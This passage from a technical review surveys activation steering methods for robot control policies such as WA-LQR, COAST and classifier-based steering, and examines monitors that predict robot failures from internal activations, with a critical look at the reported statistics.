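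Although the method uses 64 dimensions, the deviation it corrects always lies along one direction, the average difference between desirable and undesirable activations. It also treats each denoising step as a separate problem, so the gains account for later blocks but not for later steps, which might undo or magnify an edit. The researchers weaken the edits as the rollout proceeds by increasing the penalty on their size.

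### Results on LIBERO-Long

Hong and colleagues edited Cosmos-Policy's representations of the future images and robot state but not the action slots, so any effect on the arm has to come through the joint denoising. For each disturbance, they computed the directions and matrices on one LIBERO-Long task and used them on five tasks, including the original. The table shows average success over 150 rollouts, in percent.

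| Disturbance | No edit | Changed prompt | Fixed vector | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned camera | 46.0 | 46.7 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Gripper position | 61.3 | 60.7 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Image noise | 26.7 | 0.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |

WA-LQR beat the unedited policy on all three disturbances. It beat the fixed vector on the first two by nine or ten points, less than two standard errors both times, but the fixed vector did better on image noise. The paper's headline gain of up to 41 points matches the fixed vector's average gain on noise, not WA-LQR's.

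Hong and colleagues argue that feedback avoids oversteering. The fixed vector's average success on image noise fell from 67% at a strength of 0.1 to 33% at 0.15 and zero at 0.2. They don't report a similar sweep for WA-LQR, whose own settings they tuned by search.

The researchers don't compare their edits with filtering the noise out of the images before the policy receives them, which might work as well and needs no access to activations. They also don't report how the edits affect rollouts without a disturbance. A robot in use would need some way to tell which disturbance it faces.

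They chose the five tasks for each disturbance because the tasks' activations seemed to share a direction, and no direction worked for all scenes. To find such groups, they projected the activations onto three principal components and measured how well a plane separated the desirable from the undesirable ones. (In the full space, which has far more dimensions than they had samples, a plane can separate any two sets.) Separation was clear in Cosmos-Policy and in a second world-action model, DiT4DiT. In DiT4DiT, WA-LQR raised success under image noise from 15.6% to 48.9%. Separation was poor in a third model, LingBot-VA, where WA-LQR changed the averages by only three points either way and the fixed vector reduced success under noise from 59% to 38%.

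Across tasks and models, better separation was associated with larger gains. Measuring separation would be a quick test to run before steering, but this evidence comes from only three models, and LingBot-VA had less performance to recover because it was already more robust to noise. Its task groups were also taken from Cosmos-Policy.

### A subspace from successful rollouts

WA-LQR needs a known disturbance and matched pairs. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, need only rollouts labelled as successes or failures, 15 per task. They record one layer of the network that produces the actions and average over the positions in the chunk. From the successful rollouts they compute the covariance R of the activations, which measures how much they vary in each direction, and from it a matrix called a conceptor:

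C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

The conceptor multiplies an activation's component along a direction with variance λ by λ/(λ + α⁻²). With α = 1, the component keeps 90% of its size if the variance is 9, and 9% if the variance is 0.1.

They compute a second conceptor from the failures and combine the two so that a direction scores highly only if successes vary along it and failures do not. For a direction that both conceptors share, the combined score is 1/(1/a + 1/(1 − b) − 1), where a is the success score and b the failure score. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, the result is 0.73. If both are 0.9, it is 0.10. The edit mixes the combined matrix with the original activation h:

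h′ = (1 − β)h + β·C_steer·h

With β = 0.3, the two directions in the example keep 92% and 73% of their size. COAST therefore shrinks every direction and adds nothing to the activation. Directions linked only to success shrink least.

COAST can use one gate for all denoising steps or fit a separate gate to each. The table shows gains in average success, in percentage points. MetaWorld and RoboCasa are simulated benchmarks of tabletop and kitchen tasks, respectively. The MetaWorld row covers ten tasks.

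| Policy and benchmark | Success, no edit (%) | Fixed vector | SAE features | One gate | Gate per step | Successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Long | 43 | +4 | +17 | +33 | +37 | +20 |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 69 | +10 | +8 | +25 | +25 | +13 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40 | +2 | +9 | +15 | +15 | +16 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59 | +3 | +10 | +16 | +12 | +14 |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32 | +4 | +10 | +13 | +14 | +7 |

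Fitting a gate to each denoising step made little difference, so what distinguishes success from failure seems fairly stable across steps. COAST also helped π0-FAST, which has no denoising steps. On a real arm, COAST improved π0.5 by about 40 points on average over three tasks, with 15 trials per task.

These gains are probably overstated. On LIBERO and MetaWorld, Miao and colleagues used early training checkpoints because fully trained policies rarely fail there, so more training would have produced some of the gain. Their protocol sets aside rollouts for testing, but the appendix tables for MetaWorld give the best result from a sweep over settings. If nine settings each had a true success rate of 57% and were tested on 15 independent rollouts, the best of the nine results would average about 75%. The paper reports 30 test rollouts per condition, but all 30 success rates in its detailed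 π0.5 table for LIBERO are multiples of 1/15, so the true number may have been 15.

The best evidence that the gate's directions matter comes from a control gate that applies the same amounts of shrinkage along random directions. On 26 MetaWorld tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 58% of rollouts unedited, 80% with COAST and 55% with the random gate. The random gate's results also seem to be the best of a sweep, so picking the best result from a sweep doesn't by itself explain the difference.

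It is less clear what the gate captures. A gate fitted to setting up a coffee mug raised π0.5's success at opening a drawer by 60 points, while the best gate fitted to the drawer task itself raised it by 14. Miao and colleagues attribute such transfer to the policy failing in similar ways on different tasks. Gates transferred better when the two tasks' failure activations overlapped more (correlations of 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa), but overlap between their success activations made no difference. On four MetaWorld tasks that π0-FAST never completed without steering, a gate built only from failures gave success rates of 38%, 12%, 6% and 0%.

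### A classifier's weights as the steering vector

Lei and colleagues also compare successes with failures, but they test a fully trained π0.5 in unfamiliar scenes. They chose 15 LIBERO-PRO tasks with a new background or layout, on which the policy succeeded about 10% to 85% of the time. Using up to ten successes and ten failures per task, they trained a linear classifier at each layer and chunk position to predict failure. They then added the classifier's weight vector, scaled to a set fraction of the activation's size.

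They chose the edit strength in trial runs and evaluated each task on 150 further rollouts, a cleaner design than COAST's. Average success rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. The table shows how the result depended on where and when they edited.

| Edit | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.4 |
| Random direction | 44.0 |
| All positions in the one best layer, last step | 54.3 |
| A random position in each layer, last step | 57.3 |
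| The best position in each layer, all ten steps | 59.3 |
| The best position in each layer, last step | 66.2 |

"Best" here means the position where the classifier most accurately predicted failure on rollouts held back from its training. Editing only the last step worked better than editing all ten, possibly because later steps partly undo earlier edits. But Lei and colleagues don't report whether they retuned the strength for ten edits, so the edits at all ten steps may have been too strong. COAST's results don't support a general rule of editing only the last step either, since its best per-step settings for π0.5 on RoboCasa list the first denoising step for six of the seven tasks.

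Adding the average difference between successes and failures at the same positions gave 62.6%, so using the classifier's weights instead added only a few points. Average-difference vectors did much worse in Miao and colleagues' tests, perhaps because they averaged over the positions in the chunk. Sampling 16 candidate chunks and executing the one a classifier rated highest gave 58.6% and took about eight times as long to compute.

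Lei and colleagues chose the sign of the edit by trying one and switching if success kept falling as the edit grew stronger. On six of the 15 tasks and on both real-robot tasks, they ended up adding the classifier's weights, which is odd because the weights point towards failure, so subtracting them should help. Three of the four largest gains came from these tasks, including one where success rose from 39% to 90%.

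They suggest that the direction encodes some factor that tasks need in the right amount, and that some tasks have too much of it and others too little. Another possibility is that the policy corrects for the edit, as it did when researchers changed the apparent height of a mug or angle of a wrist. This is plausible because Lei and colleagues label a failed rollout as failing from the moment the gripper leaves the region that successful rollouts passed through, so the classifier may partly be detecting the arm's position. Under either explanation, the classifier's accuracy doesn't show which way to steer.

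The vectors also don't always transfer to a new disturbance of the same task. A vector from one version of "put the bowl on the plate" helped in another version where the robot also grasped the bowl badly. But when the task was to pick up the soup, a vector from a scene where the robot took butter instead of the soup lowered success in a scene where it took salad dressing.

Lei and colleagues also tested Cosmos-Policy, and raised its average success on eight tasks from 35.4% to 55.4%. Cosmos-Policy has no separate action expert, so they edited all 196 action positions in the last block, which Hong and colleagues did not edit. Lei and colleagues also tried two ways of scaling the classifier's weights and kept whichever worked better on each task.

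### Steering without editing activations

A denoising policy can also be steered through its input noise. If denoising adds no further noise, the starting noise and the observation together determine the action. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a small second policy that chooses the starting noise. Their method, DSRL, does not edit the original policy's weights or activations.

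For a real arm trained on ten demonstrations to put a cube in a bowl, about 40 practice episodes raised success from 2 of 10 attempts to 9 of 10. With π0, success at switching on a toaster rose from 5 of 20 to 18 of 20 after 80 episodes. The method can only select actions that the original policy would produce from some noise input, so it needs a policy that already succeeds occasionally.

Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, change the draft instead of its starting point. They train a separate model to predict, from the current image and a planned movement, what the scene will look like later. At each denoising step, they compare the prediction with images of wanted and unwanted outcomes, and move the draft in the direction that improves the match:

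ε′ = ε − s·√(1 − ᾱₖ)·∇d

Here ε is the policy's own noise estimate, d measures the match, s sets the guidance strength, and ᾱₖ depends on the noise level at step k. The prediction model has to handle partly denoised actions, so Du and Song add noise to the actions in its training data. In simulated tasks with drawers, switches and similar parts, the robot performed the intended behavior 70% of the time on average, 8.7 times as often as without guidance.

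Guidance depends on the quality of the outside model. Lei and colleagues also tried taking the gradient from a success classifier, but the policy did no better than without guidance (43.6% against 44.4%). They found that the classifier relied mostly on the observation, so its gradient with respect to the action was weak.

Policies that output action tokens allow a more direct method. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026), a person presses a key for one of six directions, and a program converts the direction into FAST tokens, puts them at the start of π0-FAST's output, and lets the policy complete the chunk. FAST encodes the low-frequency components of a movement first, so the first tokens determine its overall course. The arm went to the intended block in 38% of trials with one inserted token and in all trials with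 two. In a study with seven users, success at putting a banana in a drawer and closing it rose from 10% to 72.5%. The person has to notice and correct the policy's mistakes, so the improvement comes from their judgement as well as the method.

Compared with these methods, activation steering needs little data and adds almost no computing time. But it requires access to the network's internals, and none of the three methods above identifies the features it changes. A higher success rate shows that the activations contain something useful for the task, but it doesn't explain how the policy works.

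### Small diffusion policies as lookup tables

Some evidence about how plain diffusion policies work comes from their behaviour. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argue that a small one stores its demonstrations and replays whichever fits the current image best. They trained a Diffusion Policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in a different place each time. They then measured how closely each movement it produced matched a stored one:

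S = 1 − (distance to the nearest demonstration) / (distance between the nearest and second-nearest demonstrations)

If the movement is on average 0.5 cm from the nearest demonstration, and that demonstration is 5 cm from the second-nearest, S is 0.9. A movement halfway between the two demonstrations has an S of 0.5.

The scores stayed close to 1. When the cup stood between training positions, the policy reproduced one of the four neighbouring demonstrations instead of blending them. When the researchers replaced a camera image with a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy still produced movements from the training data, usually the same one or two defaults.

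They also built an explicit lookup table, which uses a trained image encoder to find the most similar stored moment and replays the movement that followed. On the real robot, it succeeded as often as the Diffusion Policy (100% on familiar cup positions) and took 0.009 seconds per plan instead of 2.65. Looking up the nearest raw images succeeded only 63.3% of the time, so success depends on how similarity is measured.

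This evidence is more direct than the success of Grachev and colleagues' lookup policy on LIBERO, because it compares the movements themselves. But it covers only one task with 30 demonstrations, and He and colleagues expect that more data could produce real generalisation. In a toy example, a large network trained on 20 points from a star-shaped curve reproduced those points, but the same network filled in the whole star when trained on 100,000 points.

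There seems to be no dedicated study that uses probes or sparse autoencoders to explain a plain diffusion policy. The closest work is by Miao and colleagues, who tested Diffusion Policy as a baseline. Steering it with SAE features raised its success on RoboCasa from 32% to 42%, but they don't describe what the features represent. *Revelio* (2024) trains sparse autoencoders on image-generating diffusion models at several layers and denoising steps, and the same method could directly test the lookup account on the cup-grasping policy. If the policy stores demonstrations, many features should each be active for only one demonstration, and steering with such a feature should make the arm reach for that demonstration's cup position, wherever the cup is.

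## Predicting a robot's failure from its activations

Lei and colleagues used the weights of a failure classifier to steer a policy. Such a classifier can also serve as an alarm that reads the activations without editing them and stops the robot or calls a person when a rollout seems to be failing. An alarm can help even if nobody understands how the policy works, as long as it goes off early and is rarely wrong.

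### A failure score from the last layer

*SAFE* (2025), the usual reference point for this work, trains a small network to turn a robot policy's final-layer activations into a failure score. The training data are activations recorded from OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST during successful and failed rollouts. Each rollout is labeled only as a success or failure, with no record of when it went wrong. One version of the network scores each time step separately and adds up the scores as the rollout continues. Another has a memory of earlier steps.

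The designers measured AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Over four simulated set-ups, the step-by-step version averaged 0.81 on the tasks it was trained on and 0.78 on tasks it had not seen in training. The best simple alternative, which compared each activation with stored ones from past successes and failures, scored 0.81 on the training tasks and 0.74 on the unseen ones. Using OpenVLA's uncertainty about its action tokens to predict failure worked about as well as guessing, with scores between 0.44 and 0.54.

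### Setting the alarm threshold

AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but an alarm needs a specific one. *SAFE* sets its threshold by conformal prediction, using only successful rollouts. In a simplified version, a researcher takes 99 successful rollouts, notes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest. A new successful rollout under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm. The threshold in *SAFE* varies over the course of the rollout. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the monitor could still miss most failures, and the guarantee no longer holds if the conditions change.

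It also matters whether the 5% refers to rollouts or to time steps. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) trained a probe that detected the steps shortly before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972. Its warning threshold was the 95th percentile of scores for single steps. When the camera images were undisturbed, warnings were active in only 2.6% of steps, but a rollout has hundreds of steps, and the monitor gave 3.32 separate warnings per rollout. Some of these may have been justified, because OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed rollouts in the paper's main test.

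Even a sound threshold gives mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and raises an alarm in 5% of successful rollouts. If a robot fails 2% of the time, then in 1,000 rollouts the monitor catches 16 of the 20 failures and flags 49 of the 980 successes. Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about a quarter, are real. In a test set with 500 failures and 500 successes, the same monitor would give 400 real alarms and 25 false ones. Researchers usually test on sets closer to this balanced one.

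One way to reduce false alarms is to require two signals. The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only if the observations are unusual and the policy's sampled actions also vary widely. It still predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a rule that needs only one of the signals. The paper recommends the one-signal rule where a failure could injure someone or break something expensive.

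### Warnings before the point of no return

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured how often a warning of failure came while the task could still be saved. They ran OpenVLA 50 times on each of the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, and 51.6% of the 500 rollouts succeeded. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features, 64 of them active at a time, on layer-0 activations averaged over the image tokens. At each time step, a logistic regression predicted the final outcome from either the SAE features or the raw activations, averaged over the last 40 steps. They held out 95 rollouts for testing.

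To find out when a failed rollout became hopeless, they restored saved simulator states and let the policy try again four times from each, with some randomness in its choices. The point of no return is the moment after which every set of four retries failed. This measure is rough because a policy with a 25% chance of success would still fail all four retries about 32% of the time. It also covers only OpenVLA's own ability to recover, and a person taking over might still save the task.

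Over all test frames, the AUROC was 0.81 for the SAE features and 0.80 for the raw activations. Both figures are inflated because successful rollouts end early, so nearly all the late frames come from failures. Before the point of no return, the figures were 0.71 and 0.65, with overlapping error margins. The table gives the SAE-based alarm's results at three thresholds on the predicted probability of failure. Lead time is the median number of steps between a timely alarm and the point of no return.

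| Threshold | Successes with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Lead time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

At the 2% failure rate in the earlier example, the strictest threshold would give about 7 timely warnings and 137 false ones per 1,000 rollouts.

### Alarms that name what went wrong

An operator can't tell from a failure score what the problem is. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from named SAE features and tested it on OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, which, like π0.5, has an action expert. They named features after concepts the simulator can label automatically, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature got a concept's name if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature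 was active, and the feature was active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept was true. They trained their SAEs on separate tokens and checked the names on new episodes, whereas Swann and colleagues averaged over tokens and named features by eye. In π0.5, names held for 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 when they applied the same rule to single coordinates of the activation.

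The monitor records whether each named feature is active, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on and off. A logistic regression combines these numbers into a weighted sum, the failure score, so the researchers can work out how much each concept contributed. Suppose "bowl grasped" is active 80% of the time in successful rollouts and has a weight of −2.5. If it has not been active at all, it adds (0 − 0.8) × (−2.5) = 2.0 to the failure score.

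To train the monitor, the researchers marked the start of each failure as the last time the robot dropped the object or, if earlier, the step by which 90% of successful rollouts had reached the first stage that the failed one never reached. They set the threshold to give 5% false alarms on the training rollouts and required three consecutive frames above it to raise an alarm. On four LIBERO tasks with displaced objects, the monitor detected 99% of π0.5's failures, with false alarms in 3% of successes. An equivalent monitor on the raw activations detected 95%, with 6% false alarms.

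Most of these alarms detect a failure that has already started rather than predict one. The median alarm came 10 steps after the marked start of the failure for the named features and 25 steps after it for the raw activations. A timer that raised an alarm once a rollout had lasted longer than 95% of successful ones was 158 steps late. On OpenVLA, 29% to 38% of the raw monitor's alarms on two of the suites came before the marked start, compared with 7% to 21% for a version of the named monitor. Ahmed and colleagues count this in favour of the named features because they think early alarms respond to something other than the failure. But the marked start is often a deadline the robot missed, and its actual mistake may have come earlier, so some of those early alarms could have been useful.

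The method explains failures much less well than it predicts them. A language model turned the record of active concepts into a short note, and the failure category it gave matched the simulator's for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A fixed rule applied to the same record matched 16. The features' names also don't always describe their effects. Holding a feature for movement along +x at a high value reduced the share of steps in which π0.5 moved that way from 36% to 6%. Jeong and colleagues saw similar reversals with probes of current height.

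### Sparse features against raw activations

Both studies compare sparse features with raw activations on the same rollouts. The table shows AUROC.

| Study | Test | Raw activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers and colleagues | OpenVLA, all test frames | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Rogers and colleagues | OpenVLA, before the point of no return | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
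| Ahmed and colleagues | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | π0.5, real arm, pot and lid on a stove | 0.74 | 0.70 |
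| Ahmed and colleagues | π0.5, real arm, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Sparse features are ahead in four rows, behind in four and level in two, and the error margins overlap wherever the researchers report them. Sparse features therefore detect failures about as well as a simple model on the raw activations. Ahmed and colleagues report higher scores for some variants of their monitor, such as 0.97 on LIBERO-Goal and 0.84 on the stove task, but they give no matching variants for the raw activations. On the real arm, they also picked the best of several monitors using only 19 to 22 attempts per task.

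Named explanations are the better argument for sparse features, but Ahmed and colleagues needed labels for every concept to name the features. They could have used the same labels to train one linear probe per concept, and their own probes decoded every concept on the real robot. A monitor built from these probes would give named explanations without an SAE, but they don't test such a monitor. An SAE would have a clearer advantage if it found a cause of failure that nobody thought to label.

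### Probes for task progress

Another approach needs no examples of failure. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on π0.5 to predict the fraction of a task that remains, 1 − t/T, where t is the current step and T is the length of the successful demonstration. A monitor compares the probe's prediction with the fraction expected from the average length of successful rollouts. If that average is 200 steps, half the task should remain at step 100. If the probe predicts 0.8 at that step, the robot is behind by 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if this gap exceeds a threshold.

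The probe predicted progress with an R² of 0.95, but its output barely changed when the researchers named a different object in the instruction, so it apparently relied on the images alone. A version trained to respond to the instruction had an R² of only 0.33. The first probe's insensitivity to the instruction is a serious weakness because the policy did not respond to the change either, and reached for the original object in all ten test episodes. A monitor that predicts progress from the images would probably show steady progress while the robot carried out the wrong task.

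Adding the probe's direction to the activations didn't move the policy's actions towards those of a later stage, so progress may be another quantity that the policy encodes but doesn't use. However, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only one layer and one strength. A monitor can read progress from the activations whether or not the policy uses it.

In *Progress Probes P²* (October 2026), Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues compared the monitor with others on 600 simulated rollouts of π0.5, half of them failures, and labelled by hand when each failure occurred. The table gives AUROC for distinguishing failed rollouts from successful ones, and for distinguishing the steps after a failure from all other steps. FAIL-Detect, an earlier method, flags inputs that look unlike those from successful rollouts.

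| Monitor | Trained on failures | Rollouts, familiar tasks | Steps, familiar tasks | Rollouts, unseen tasks | Steps, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 | 0.794 |
| *SAFE*, step by step | Yes | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.866 |
| FAIL-Detect on activations | No | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.634 | 0.571 |
| FAIL-Detect on images | No | 0.881 | 0.857 | 0.667 | 0.656 |

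The progress probe is good at identifying failed rollouts but worse at identifying the moment of failure. This may be partly because its formula includes elapsed time. If the probe always gave the same reading, the score would still rise with time, and the monitor would flag any rollout that lasted too long. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't compare the probe with a plain timer. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it had detected 19% of failures halfway through the rollout and 64% by the end, compared with 77% by the end for *SAFE*. Each reading took 0.026 milliseconds, compared with 550 for the 4-billion-parameter vision-language model they used for comparison.

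In tests on a real arm, with 20 rollouts for each of six tasks, the paper reports an average AUROC of 0.78 for the probe, the best of any monitor. But the probe's scores on the separate tasks average 0.72, and FAIL-Detect's scores on activations average 0.76 instead of the reported 0.69. The reported averages may pool all the time steps. On one task, pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26 when its training included the task and 0.84 when it didn't. The paper doesn't explain this difference, and with so few rollouts it could be noise.

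### New tasks, scenes and robots

Monitors that learn what normal activations look like transfer badly to new tasks. In the October comparison, FAIL-Detect on activations dropped from 0.904 to 0.634 on unseen tasks, while the progress probe and the *SAFE* detector lost little. The monitors had not seen these tasks, but the policy had been fine-tuned on them. The real-arm tests in *SAFE* are closer to a new situation for the policy as well, because they used a π0-FAST model trained on DROID and no demonstrations were collected for the 13 test tasks. The *SAFE* detector had the best AUROC in those tests, though a method that compares activations with stored ones and needs no training came close.

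Changes in the images are harder for monitors to handle. Mahato and Ren trained a probe on rollouts with part of the camera image blacked out, and its score fell from 0.972 to 0.689 when they shifted the image instead. The 0.972 may itself be too high, because the training and test rollouts began from the same states. The progress probe, which is trained only on undisturbed successes, scored 0.960 at telling rollouts with disturbed images from normal ones, while the step-by-step *SAFE* detector scored 0.894 on disturbances missing from its training. This test measures how well a monitor detects disturbed images, which is not quite the same as detecting failure.

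None of these studies moved a trained monitor from one robot to another. *SAFE* lists this as an open question, and the later studies trained new monitors for each robot.

### Failure or a difficult scene

A monitor can also score well by distinguishing difficult tasks from easy ones. In the study by Rogers and colleagues, OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting a book in a caddy. Scoring each rollout by OpenVLA's failure rate on its task would give an AUROC of about 0.70 over the 500 rollouts. The SAE monitor scored 0.68 in the first 80 steps and 0.71 before the point of no return. Its predictions may therefore reflect little more than which task was being run, which would be easy to identify from the monitor's inputs, activations from image tokens at the start of the network.

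Some individual features associated with failure may also identify a difficult task rather than failure itself. For each feature, Rogers and colleagues took the 30 rollouts that activated it most. For three of the five features most associated with failure, all 30 came from a single task. The descriptions they report for these three come from the moka-pot task, where almost any 30 rollouts would be mostly failures. Feature 480 is more convincing because its top 30 rollouts came from four tasks and included 29 failures, and it often became active when the robot stalled near an object. Block 1515 from Swann and colleagues also tracks an event within a task, recovery from a failed grasp.

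Comparing successes and failures of the same task would remove this shortcut. The real-arm tests in *SAFE* used 30 successes and 30 failures for every task, so knowing the task gave no advantage. Rollout length is a similar shortcut, because failed rollouts in simulation usually run until the time limit. Ahmed and colleagues removed it for LingBot-VLA by scoring only the opening frames, which gave an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.72. Some of the drop in AUROC is unavoidable, since most of the failures at lifting the pot happened after those frames.

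### Harmful behaviour

None of the failure monitors above was tested on whether it warns of harm to people or property. Their labels record whether the robot completed the task, and LIBERO would count a rollout as a success even if the arm knocked over a glass on the way. The closest tests are some real-arm tasks in the October progress-probe study that require the robot not to spill coffee or push a spoon off a plate.

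Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, looked for signs of danger in the activations of three VLAs. They showed the models frames from 1,506 videos of household robots causing harm and measured how unusual the change in activations was from one frame to the next. The changes peaked when the harm became visible, more strongly in the vision and language parts of the models than in the part that produces actions. After the researchers controlled for movement and changes in appearance, the difference in the vision and language parts shrank to about a third. Much of the signal therefore reflects a sudden change in the picture, which harmless events also cause. The first predicted movement usually went towards the danger, but Vo and Phung didn't compare it with movements in calm scenes, so the danger may have had no influence on it.

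Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, found that linear probes separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly in the models that two VLAs were built on, but less well after robot training.

Other researchers use activations to prevent harm without predicting failure. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses a few attention heads of a VLA to identify the object the robot is heading for, so a separate filter can keep the arm from hitting anything else. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) learns a dictionary of directions for a small set of dangerous concepts.

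Ordinary sensors may give better warnings of collisions. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested robots that navigate by written instructions. At positions where the robot had not yet stalled, signals computed from the policies' outputs predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.65, while depth measurements scored 0.71 to 0.85. Activations might predict collisions better than outputs do, but a monitor based on them would be worth adding only if it beat the depth camera.
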